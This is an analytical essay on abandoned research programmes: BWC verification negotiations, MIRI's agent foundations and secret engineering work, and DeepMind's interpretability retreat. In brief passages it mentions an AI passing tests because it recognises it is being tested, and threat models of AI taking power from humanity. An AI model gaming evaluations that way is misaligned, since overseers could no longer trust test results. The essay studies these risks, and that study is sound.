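On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, who led the American delegation, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the draft protocol and that no amendment would make it acceptable. According to Rosenberg, an internal review had found 38 problems. The main objections were that the protocol was too weak to catch cheats, would expose military and commercial secrets, and threatened export controls.

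The objection about secrets had some basis. A drug company's most valuable property may be a strain of microbe, and a competitor that obtained a few cells could grow more. Visitors to a biodefence laboratory might learn which diseases a country could not yet protect its soldiers against. Rosenberg replied that the text exempted most drug factories from declaration, and that American companies already accepted more intrusive inspections by the Food and Drug Administration. The United States had also accepted tougher rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows inspectors to take samples. Mahley himself had told Congress in September 2000 that the impact on American facilities "should be manageable".

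The comparison with drug regulators is weaker than it looks, since regulators work for the government of the country they inspect or for a customer, whereas an international team might include citizens of a country suspected of having a weapons programme. But the chemical treaty has that problem too. On the whole, the text seems to have dealt with most of the commercial objection, but the same limits would make weapons work harder to find. Visitors would take no samples, and the host would have two weeks' notice and choose what to show them, so they would learn few commercial secrets and little about any weapons programme.

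Supporters also had evidence from 12 trial visits that other countries, mostly American allies, reported during the negotiations. Half of the visits involved more than one country or included foreign observers. According to Rosenberg, the reporting countries concluded from all 12 that such visits would increase confidence in compliance and that hosts could protect confidential information. The United States submitted no official reports of trials.

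These trials are good evidence about the burden on a host, but much weaker evidence about how often inspectors would miss something hidden, because the hosts were volunteers with nothing to hide. In a better experiment, one team would have hidden a mock weapons programme in a working factory and another would have tried to find it. After the American withdrawal, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, an editorial in a journal of the Harvard Sussex Program, proposed joint field trials of declarations, visits and eventually investigations. No government set up a research effort comparable to the one that followed the first failure to detect underground nuclear tests.

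The dispute over exports concerned the Australia Group, countries that coordinate limits on selling equipment and organisms that could help a weapons programme. Iran, China, India and Pakistan wanted the protocol to abolish such arrangements. Rosenberg pointed out that Tóth's text contained only guidelines, which each country could apply as it chose. Ward agreed that the text had largely avoided the radical demands, but he worried that these countries would refuse to sign without further concessions.

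### Two standards

"Effective verification" has a particular meaning in American arms control. In the 1970s officials asked whether the United States could "adequately" verify a treaty on nuclear missiles, meaning that it could detect cheating on a dangerous scale in time to respond. The Reagan administration wanted a standard that sounded stricter and demanded "effective" verification. In 1988 Paul Nitze, one of its arms control advisers, told the Senate that this meant detecting any militarily significant violation early enough to deny the other side the benefit, which was close to the old standard. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that the United States should also be able to detect patterns of smaller violations.

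The standard was designed for missiles. A country needs many extra missiles to change the nuclear balance, and years to build them, so monitors can miss a few and still meet the standard. For biological weapons, a few kilograms produced within days would be a militarily significant violation, according to Ward's figures. The standard is therefore much harder for inspectors to meet, and no version of the protocol came close to meeting it.

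Rosenberg accepted this, telling Congress in June 2001 that a system able to detect violations with high confidence "is not possible" and that the negotiators had never tried to design one. They wanted to deter some governments by increasing the risk of discovery, reassure countries that were complying, and provide a way to settle false accusations.

An invented example shows how far apart the two standards are. Suppose the world has 1,000 declared facilities, one of which hides a weapons programme, and inspectors visit 100 at random each year. A visit to the guilty facility has a 20% chance of raising serious suspicion. A visit to an innocent one has a 5% chance of doing so by mistake. The guilty facility then has a 2% chance of exposure in any year:

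0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

A weapons programme with a 2% chance of exposure each year has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, chance of exposure over ten years. Inspectors would wrongly suspect about 50 innocent facilities in the same period. The inspection system fails the standard of effective verification because it would probably miss the programme for a decade.

Whether inspections would deter a violator depended on facts that nobody had measured. An 18% risk might be enough to stop a government that feared sanctions or a military attack, especially if intelligence agencies could tell inspectors where to go. It might not stop one that expected to explain away the evidence. False alarms would also do some harm, and a country that passed its inspections could claim they proved its innocence.

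So each side's conclusion followed from its own standard, and pointing out that the protocol could not reliably catch cheats did not answer its supporters. But the American government also objected on the supporters' own terms. Mahley said in July 2001 that the text would do little to deter countries seeking biological weapons. Ten months earlier he had told Congress that greater transparency could "complicate the efforts of countries to cheat". The text had since become weaker in some respects, and he may have changed his mind for that reason, but the government did not publish its detailed critique.

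The historical evidence on deterrence is thin. Rosenberg thought that a demand to inspect Sverdlovsk in 1979 would have forced the Soviet Union to refuse openly, and might have slowed its later build-up. That is possible, but the Soviet programme kept growing after the United States publicly raised its suspicions about the outbreak in 1980.

### Whether political will was the obstacle

Supporters' strongest reply was that the United States had helped create the weakness it complained of. According to Rosenberg, American negotiators insisted on loopholes for biodefence facilities, opposed declarations by production plants other than vaccine plants, and helped keep sampling out of visits. They also changed the stated aim of random visits from confirming that declarations were accurate to increasing confidence in their consistency. Britain and the rest of the European Union had wanted a stronger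 system. Rosenberg blamed middle-ranking officials who protected their own agencies while nobody senior overruled them. Rosenberg contrasted this with the first President Bush's determination to finish the chemical weapons treaty.

Ward's account supports part of this. He described American officials as "sharply divided" from 1995 to 2000 between those who wanted to copy the chemical treaty and those who thought it a false model, and he said this division kept the United States from leading. But he denied that the United States was ultimately responsible for the failure. The group worked by consensus, and several members were themselves suspected of having weapons programmes. Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks from the text. Pakistan wanted a right to refuse any investigation on national security grounds. In May 2001, nearly three months before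 the American announcement, a group that included China, Iran and Pakistan called for a return to the earlier draft, which was full of unresolved disagreements.

Ward makes a convincing case that the talks were in serious trouble, but he can't show that they were certain to fail. Negotiators had completed the treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear testing despite late objections that threatened both. On either account, politics stopped the protocol before anyone could find out how well it worked. More political will could have produced longer lists of declared sites, shorter notice of inspections, and sampling, but a vaccine fermenter would still have looked like a weapons fermenter. Even the stronger British version would therefore have failed the American standard.

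### What took the protocol's place

The treaty's members met again in November 2001, weeks after someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The United States proposed that countries rely on national measures, such as criminalizing biological weapons work and tightening security at laboratories. On the last day it also proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the angry delegates suspended the conference for a year.

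In 2002 the treaty's members settled for annual meetings, at which experts and then diplomats discussed topics such as criminal law, the security of dangerous organisms, disease surveillance and codes of conduct for scientists. Participants could exchange advice but not negotiate binding rules. In 2004 the Security Council required every country to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other private groups to acquire biological weapons. Two years later the treaty's members agreed to set up a support unit in Geneva with a staff of three, initially for five years.

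This work was useful against thieves and terrorists, and it did not depend on solving the problem of inspection. It offered little protection against a government that wanted the weapons, because that government would be enforcing the laws. The Harvard Sussex editorial had made this point in 2001. In 2009 the Obama administration kept the previous administration's position, announcing that it would not try to revive the protocol on the grounds that such a binding agreement would not improve security.

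### The return of verification, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 a review conference put verification back on the agenda and set up a working group on seven topics, including compliance, scientific advice and help for poorer countries. The conference encouraged the group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but the group missed that date.

In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, welcomed the attention from a head of state. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) reported that Russia called the idea "brilliant", and that some experts increasingly believe true verification may be impossible. He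 did not expect any AI tool to solve the verification problem by itself, but he saw a rare chance to involve the US government, which had long resisted such proposals.

The details were slow to appear. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, written by an observer who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years, recounts that the United States submitted no working paper to the talks that December and held a lunchtime event instead. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised a discussion of how AI could contribute to verification, and began with the question of what AI is. The American official Thomas DiNanno suggested using AI to help countries complete their voluntary reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He also said AI might eventually support verification measures, but he did not mention AI when he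 returned to verification at the end of his speech.

Several of these proposals resemble measures on the VEREX list, and AI could make them much cheaper. Software can compare a country's declarations with its scientific papers and equipment purchases more thoroughly than a small staff could. This would help with transparency, and perhaps with choosing which sites to visit. It would help less with effective verification, because better analysis cannot supply facts a government has kept out of the records.

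By February 2026 the working group's members broadly agreed that the next review conference, in 2027, should create another group on compliance and verification. The United States wanted that group to consider only the ban itself and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Many other countries wanted a wider scope, and some wanted it to include the treaty's promises on peaceful trade and cooperation, which countries had already argued over in the 1990s. Members also disagreed about whether every verification measure had to be legally binding.

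The gap was narrower after the August session. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed on almost all of the text about what the new group would discuss on verification, and on 93.5% of the whole report, counting text accepted only in informal meetings. The agreement is provisional because any member can still reject the complete document, and Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identified export controls as one of the most contested subjects.

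The final session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Even if it succeeds, it will produce only a plan for more talks about verification. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie heard individual delegates wonder whether a different forum might work better. He thought the obvious choice would be the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons but not their possession.

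## MIRI gives up its main alignment programme, 2013 to 2026

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) kept secret most of its work on the project it gave up in December 2020, so outsiders have much less evidence for judging that project than for judging the plan for biological inspections. The negotiators in Geneva left behind a draft text, reports of trial visits and a long public quarrel, which anyone can still use to judge their plan.

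Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the institute in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, divides its later technical work into two periods in a strategy update (MIRI, 2024). From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, mathematical research on what goal-directed reasoning is. From 2017 to 2020 its main effort was a more secretive engineering programme. The 2020 verdict was only about the engineering programme, although people often take it to be about both.

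### Agent foundations

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, set out the first agenda in 2014. Much of it concerned four problems about highly reliable agents: how a reasoner can model a world that includes itself, how it should make decisions, how it should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet proved, and how it can trust a future version of itself. Other parts covered designs that tolerate mistakes and how to specify what an AI should value.

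MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) describes the aim as "deconfusion", which meant being able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". MIRI did not expect its research to produce a blueprint for a safe AI. Yudkowsky compared the problem to that of a civilisation trying to land on the moon before it had calculus or Newton's laws. Its engineers would need to understand orbits before they could usefully argue about rocket designs.

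### How an agent could trust its successor

Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and may open a valve only after proving that doing so is safe. It reasons in a formal system T, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic. The agent can build a successor with faster hardware that also reasons in T. Approving the successor looks easy, since it will follow the same rule about valves and find more proofs.

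The agent can't check the successor's actions one by one, because the point of building it is that it will find proofs the agent has not found. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by the MIRI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, calls this kind of trust Vingean reflection. The agent has to be confident that its future self will pursue its goals intelligently without predicting exactly what that future self will do. It might reason like this:

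1. The successor will open the valve only if T proves that opening it is safe.
2. If T proves that opening the valve is safe, then opening it is safe.
3. So the successor will open the valve only if opening it is safe.

The trouble is in step 2. If S stands for "opening the valve is safe" and □S for "T proves S", then step 2 is □S → S. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if T proves □S → S, then T proves S. So the agent can take step 2 only if it can already prove that opening the valve is safe, in which case it doesn't need the successor. If T proved step 2 for every sentence, it would prove every sentence, including false ones.

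The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Logicians can construct a sentence L for which T proves

L ↔ (□L → S)

L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then S". If T proves L, then T also proves □L, and from L and □L it can derive S. T can formalise this argument, so it proves □L → □S. By assumption, T also proves □S → S. Together these give □L → S, which is equivalent to L. T therefore proves L, and hence □L and S, without using any fact about valves.

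The same obstacle applies when an agent relies on a helper. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagined an agent that programs a helper to reason in the agent's own formal system and report when it has proved that an action is justified. The agent knows exactly how the helper works but still can't act on the report. It can't fully trust itself either. Even if it has a short proof that an astronomically long proof justifying an action exists, it can't act on the short proof.

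One repair is to give the agent the system T plus an axiom stating that whatever T proves is true. The agent can then trust a successor that uses T alone. But that successor can trust only something weaker than itself, so each generation has one fewer such axiom than the last, and a line that starts with ten runs out after ten generations. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in a 2013 draft. A commenter on a guide to that draft, *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, suggested a simpler rule, under which the agent would check only that its successor demands proofs in T and passes the same restriction on. The commenter noted that this would stop later generations from ever improving their logic.

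*A simple model of the Löbstacle* explains that the strongest of the other repairs make the system inconsistent, while weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination. For instance, an agent that has to press a button at some point may leave the job to a successor it trusts to press it, and each successor may do the same.

In 2018 Soares announced that he had stumbled across a solution to the original version of the problem while working on something else. MIRI promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and listed it as forthcoming again in that year's fundraiser. But *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), which returns to the problem, describes Löb's theorem as a significant obstacle for agents that reason by proof and cites no such paper.

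### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known result concerned the third problem on the agenda, how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so the probability that a particular distant digit of π is a 7 must be 0 or 1, even for someone who cannot calculate it.

*Logical Induction* (2016) and its shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 50 cents means the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 50% and will buy or sell at that price. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy that risks a limited amount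 of money can make unlimited profits from it. A strategy is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of trading days.

Suppose the market keeps offering shares in claims that some very distant digit of π is a 7, and always prices them at 50 cents. A trader can't compute the digits but has noticed that about a tenth of the known ones are sevens. The trader sells a share, waits until someone works out the digit, and then sells another. Nine times out of ten the trader keeps the 50 cents, and the tenth time has to pay out a dollar and is 50 cents worse off. The average profit per share is

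0.9 × $0.50 − 0.1 × $0.50 = $0.40

This profit grows without limit as sales continue, so a logical inductor can't keep its price at 50 cents. Its prices have to settle near 10 cents unless an efficient strategy can predict the digits better.

The paper gives an algorithm that meets this standard. It gives budgets to a growing list of trading programs and each day searches for prices at which their combined trades would make almost nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that any logical inductor has several other useful properties. It learns to predict which sentences are provable before anyone has proved them, and it comes to place great trust in its own future beliefs. This self-trust matters for the successor problem because Stuart Armstrong, a researcher associated with MIRI, had pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities.

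These guarantees apply only in the long run. Early on, as Demski and colleagues point out, a logical inductor's beliefs "can be almost anything". The algorithm is also impractical. *Logical Induction* suggests comparing it with Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, which no computer can carry out, and calls the result "a first step". A logical inductor also lacks a theory of how to act on its beliefs, and the decision theory MIRI's researchers preferred relies heavily on an agent's earliest beliefs, which are a logical inductor's worst.

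### What outside reviewers thought

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of AI safety work, asked outside academics and its own technical advisers to assess a set of MIRI's papers that did not include *Logical Induction*. Many of the reviewers were unimpressed. According to Open Philanthropy's summary of one discussion, its advisers considered the work comparable to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about the research but still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because few other groups were working on the problem.

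A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine learning researcher whom its advisers rated highly had reviewed the logical induction work very positively. So outsiders did change their minds about agent foundations because of a paper.

The reviewers were also judging something MIRI considered secondary. Soares was excited about logical induction because, a few years earlier, nobody could write down any reasonable theory of probabilities for mathematical claims. A sceptic could complain, as Lakatos did about Carnap's work, that agent foundations ended up solving problems of its own making. MIRI could reply that its researchers had become less confused, but it is hard for outsiders to check this or to tell how much confusion is left.

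### The programme of 2017

Engineers build modern AI systems mainly by gradient descent. They start with a network of adjustable numbers, measure its errors on a task, change each number slightly to reduce the errors, and repeat this a vast number of times. The resulting system may work very well without anyone knowing how. MIRI's staff worried that such a system could pursue something other than what its trainers had selected for. They gave the example of humans, who use birth control even though evolution selected them for passing on their genes.

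In the new programme, MIRI wanted to build capable systems on "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", designed from the start so that people could understand and direct them. It hoped to find parts of thinking that could be made transparent without going back to the hand-written rules of early AI, and to test some of the deeper alignment problems in software. The ideas came from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who had begun a forerunner of the work about three years before the 2018 update.

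MIRI said little more about the technical content, except that much of its code was in Haskell, a language popular with mathematically minded programmers. The new methods had to be about as widely applicable as existing ones but did not have to be as fast, and MIRI warned that they would not be used to classify pictures of cats any time soon.

Good engineers could contribute to the programme, whereas agent foundations had needed a rare kind of mathematician. Soares also thought researchers could more easily see what to do next than they could in the older work. "None of us expect this research to die soon", he wrote in November 2018, and some of his colleagues hoped it might help them approach every basic alignment problem on their list.

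In the same update MIRI announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless someone made a case for releasing them. MIRI mainly worried that a better understanding of how to direct an AI might also help people build more powerful ones. It couldn't tell in advance whether its discoveries would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors, makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so its inventor could safely publish it. Probability theory turned out to be central to the development of machine learning. MIRI's researchers also reported thinking more freely when they knew that nobody would publish what they said.

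MIRI openly acknowledged the drawbacks. It would get less feedback from other scientists, find it harder to recruit, and give donors less information for deciding whether to support the work. It still expected to move significantly faster overall. MIRI did not mention that other researchers would learn very little from the programme's failure if it failed, a drawback that later became important.

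### The statement of December 2020

At the end of 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" but disappointment with its concrete results. A year later Soares announced that the project had largely failed, meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. This was a decision about where to put effort, and Soares did not describe any experiment or proof that had settled the matter.

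He gave three possible causes without choosing among them, and each has different implications for anyone thinking of trying again. If MIRI carried out the work badly, a better team could repeat it. If the theory was flawed, someone would have to correct it first. If the domain is very hard, neither a better team nor a small correction would be enough. Nobody knew the cause and, as one would expect, MIRI's staff responded differently: some left, others tried to rescue the research, and the rest looked for something new.

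The clearest reason Soares gave was time. Alignment researchers were "working under a deadline", he wrote, and if work was going slowly enough, "we're better off giving up and pivoting to new projects" with a real chance of success. This argument applies whatever the reason for the slow progress, but it depends on estimates of the deadline and the remaining work, and the statement includes neither. It also seems to require a better project to move to. MIRI did not have one, because its leaders were still pessimistic about nearly every other alignment proposal they had seen, so they were giving up the programme to search for an alternative.

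The statement therefore best fits the sense of "intractable" in which success would not come in time. Money was not the problem, although it had been for the magnetic mirror. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, and MIRI was financially comfortable enough to skip its usual winter fundraiser.

Work on agent foundations continued, and in the same 2020 statement MIRI named two new pieces of it as its most interesting public work of the year. One was Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. The other was Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when none of one's hypotheses is exactly right. The agent foundations team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, and MIRI did not try to expand it.

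### The turn to policy

By late 2021 Yudkowsky was describing the situation as "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. In January 2024 Bourgon announced that MIRI would probably prioritise policy and communications over research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

MIRI's leaders lost more of their hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was more impressive than some of them had expected. In a poll that autumn, the median MIRI researcher expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people in every area, within nine years.

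The public response to AI risk had also changed. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for a worldwide moratorium was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon attended a Senate forum that opened with a question about the probability of doom. Until recently, he wrote, MIRI had much more hope in a technical solution because it thought an international halt would be so difficult.

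Efforts like the new plan "seem very unlikely to save us", Bourgon wrote, "but all other plans we know of seem even less likely to succeed". Because he considered every plan unlikely to succeed, small changes in his estimates could reverse the ranking. The evidence for the policy work was mostly that it had attracted attention, which is still several steps from a treaty.

A footnote contains a dissent headed "Lisa comments", almost certainly written by Lisa Thiergart, the only Lisa among the colleagues Bourgon thanked for their thoughts on the post. Thiergart supported a short push on policy but thought that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the longer run, and wanted to hire more people for experimental work. Thiergart also wanted to make technical arguments to government scientists, regulators and the leaders of AI companies, rather than philosophical ones to the public. Over the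 next one to three years, Thiergart expected more from a scientific consensus than from regulation. MIRI later built up a technical governance team, which does some of what Thiergart proposed.

Readers on the forum LessWrong raised other objections. One estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to develop original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. This reader pointed out that physicists had spent decades looking for the ether, and made rapid progress once Einstein dropped the idea of absolute rest. Another reader had thought since 2011 that MIRI was overconfident about solving alignment quickly, and now thought it was overconfident about how hard the problem was. A third worried that MIRI had demoralised young people who might have worked on alignment. Someone replied that demoralising them would be good if the solutions were out of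 reach.

### The end of the agent foundations team

In June 2024 MIRI announced that it was parting ways with the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly doubtful that such work would produce significant results in the time available. The managers considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it under MIRI's legal umbrella as a separate group with its own funding, but decided against both.

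This puzzled some supporters. If a halt is meant to gain time, somebody has to use that time, and agent foundations looked like a natural candidate. In the comments on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, someone replying from MIRI's side explained that its leaders did not have "enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations to support it themselves. They still thought it was good that the work existed, and added that MIRI continued to sponsor some other alignment research. MIRI's decision not to fund the work was therefore a weaker judgement than saying that nobody should do it. A network called AFFINE applied for funding on behalf of several former MIRI members, but received relatively little.

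Demski was one of the researchers who lost their jobs. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski reported feeling somewhat burned out by secret research. There had always been an idea at MIRI that "something would happen" if the researchers came up with something good enough, but Demski never learned quite what. Demski also thought secrecy slowed research significantly because it removed feedback, whereas MIRI had predicted in 2018 that secrecy would speed research up. This is one person's impression, and Demski's best-known work was public, but MIRI has not published any comparison showing the speed-up it expected.

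In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee speaking personally still defended the earlier work, calling the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency.

### What MIRI does now

MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year, close to the $7.7 million it spent in 2020, when its staff was largest. It had a communications team of about seven people and a governance team, which drafted an international agreement to halt superintelligence development. It still supported a small amount of alignment research. Its main product of 2025 was Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list.

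For 2026 MIRI's central forecast was $8 million:

| Area | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outreach | $3.2 million |
| Operations | $2.6 million |
| Research, mostly on governance | $2.3 million |

MIRI's first fundraiser in six years had a target of $6 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds. It raised just over $1.8 million from supporters and secured all the matching money. Some large donations followed in the first half of 2026. By summer, MIRI was publishing news and commentary about AI every day, including on jobs and privacy, hoping that readers who came for those subjects would also become interested in the danger of extinction.

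### The researchers who carried on

Demski kept working on how agents could trust each other without relying on proofs, and published several theorems with colleagues in March 2025. The researchers say that a property of an agent "tiles" if the agent would choose to keep it when able to modify itself. This matters because a restraint against harming people is not much use if an AI would choose to remove it.

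Some ordinary theories of rational choice fail this test. Suppose a being that can predict you perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being asks you for $10. If it lands tails, it gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth

½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45

Once the coin has landed heads, paying is a pure loss, so an agent that follows the usual theories will refuse. Such an agent would want to rewrite itself before the toss. An agent that follows updateless decision theory avoids this problem by doing whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned how the coin landed.

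Demski and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent following this theory never strictly prefers to modify itself. In the most interesting version, the agent knows only that it will follow the same decision rule later, not what it will do, which is close to what MIRI wanted in 2013. But the proof requires strong assumptions. Each self-modification can change only one of the agent's future responses, and the agent must estimate the value of its future choice at least as highly as if it already knew what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

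They also had to rule out coordination failures. Suppose an agent must press a button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability q to its other self pressing red, then red has an expected payoff of 5q dollars and green 10(1 − q), so it should press red whenever q is above two-thirds. The agent can therefore press red both times and get $5 instead of $10, and if it foresees this, it has a good reason to rewrite itself.

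*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a later note, weakens the chess-move assumption. If the agent misjudges its future choice by a small amount, it might prefer a self-modification by at most the same amount, so the error does not grow. To remove the problem, the agent would have to learn until the error shrank to zero for every possible self-modification.

Other researchers have looked for different ways past Löb's theorem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can make statements about itself, and proposes two that don't. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) studies reasoning that estimates quantities from incomplete arguments. It suggests that such a reasoner might be able to trust itself, but says researchers need a clearer idea of how the reasoner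 would work before they can investigate this properly.

Researchers have therefore continued to make progress on the problem of 2013, but none of it is close to practical use. Demski and colleagues call their results sketches and say such theorems have "a long way to go" before they can offer significant practical advice. Supporters of the field can cite the new theorems as progress, though Soares and Yudkowsky can reply that the work still has far to go.

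### What an unpublished failure can show

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had written papers with MIRI's staff, made the best-known case against drawing large conclusions from MIRI's experience. In June 2022, Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect that AI would kill everyone, and Christiano replied with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that AI had a good chance of permanently taking power away from humanity, but he thought Yudkowsky's confidence that alignment was difficult rested largely on Yudkowsky's own attempts to solve it. He argued that society had spent very little effort on the problem, and that MIRI would probably have failed at most of the problems that established scientific fields solve routinely. MIRI had looked for a precise mathematical account of an AI that accepts correction without finding one, which Christiano considered only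 weak evidence that none existed.

Christiano also objected to a step in Yudkowsky's reasoning. Even if people have to get alignment right the first time an AI is able to overpower them, they may still be able to learn from weaker systems. Christiano expected those systems to provide useful experiments, and to help with the research itself, before any AI could defeat humanity.

His argument is a good objection to inferring from MIRI's failure that alignment is difficult. It is a weaker objection to the decision of December 2020, since a small team making slow progress may have good reason to stop even if a larger one could succeed. In 2024 MIRI made a much broader claim, that the whole field was very unlikely to succeed in time. The failure of one secret project is poor evidence for that claim, but MIRI had other grounds for it. It thought most alignment researchers were working on side issues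 or assuming the hard parts away, and outsiders can check that criticism because those researchers publish.

The failure gives outsiders some evidence. Soares and Yudkowsky had strong reasons to want the programme to succeed, so their loss of hope is more credible than a rival's criticism. The failure probably shows that a handful of capable people, with adequate funding and about three years, did not find the approach easy. But the same leaders had been confident two years earlier, so their forecasts should be treated with caution, whether optimistic or pessimistic. How much the failure should lower anyone's estimate that the problem can be solved depends on how likely a team like this was to succeed if it could be.

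Outsiders can't check Soares's three explanations for mistakes because they can't see what the MIRI team built or where it got stuck. Todd Rider, by contrast, published the assumptions behind his case against proton–boron fusion, so physicists could replace the old reaction rates and recalculate. Someone who has the MIRI team's idea today might spend three years repeating its work.

MIRI could still publish a detailed account of the programme. Its strongest reason for secrecy in 2018 was that a successful theory might help people build more powerful AI. That worry is smaller for a project that did not succeed, but it remains because Soares still had some hope in the underlying theory when he stopped. If he was right, the parts most useful to a new team might also be the ones MIRI would least want to release.

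## Google DeepMind's retreat from fully reverse-engineering neural networks, 2023 to 2026

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the experiments behind its decision to give up its main goal, which was to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Outsiders can therefore check its reasoning, which they can't do with MIRI's secret programme. The team worked on mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, and had hoped to recover those computations much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. In December 2025 it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had switched to narrower problems with measurable results. Within a year of the announcement, other researchers reported that the parts of a network may be much easier to read than most of the field had thought.

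Fully reverse-engineering neural networks appealed to safety researchers because good behaviour can have different causes. An AI system might pass a test because it has the aims its developers intended, or because it has recognised that it is being tested. A complete account of its computations could distinguish these cases even if its behaviour did not.

### More concepts than neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron produces a number called its activation. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things rather than to one concept each, which made networks harder to read. A well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

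The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. It could do this by giving each concept a pattern of activation across many neurons instead of a neuron of its own. Here is an invented example with two neurons and three concepts:

| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 1 | 0 |
| Legal language | −0.5 | 0.87 |
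| DNA sequences | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The first neuron responds to all three concepts, so it looks meaningless on its own. A concept's score, which measures how strongly it is present, is the sum of each neuron's activation multiplied by the matching number in the table. Hebrew text produces the activations (1, 0), which score 1 for Hebrew and −0.5 for each of the others. If negative scores count as zero, only Hebrew remains. A contract in Hebrew produces the sum of two patterns, (0.5, 0.87), which scores about 0.5 for both Hebrew and legal language. But if all three concepts are present, the patterns cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only if most concepts are absent most of the time.

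If networks do this, studying neurons one at a time will fail. Researchers would first have to find the patterns, without knowing in advance what they stand for or how many there are.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features, which researchers hope will match the concepts. If x is the list of activations, the SAE computes a strength for each feature and then tries to rebuild x from the strengths:

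f = ReLU(W₁(x − b₁) + b₂)

x̂ = W₂f + b₁

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the tables of numbers W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ to make the following loss as small as possible over a large body of text:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is a charge for using features, and λ sets the price.

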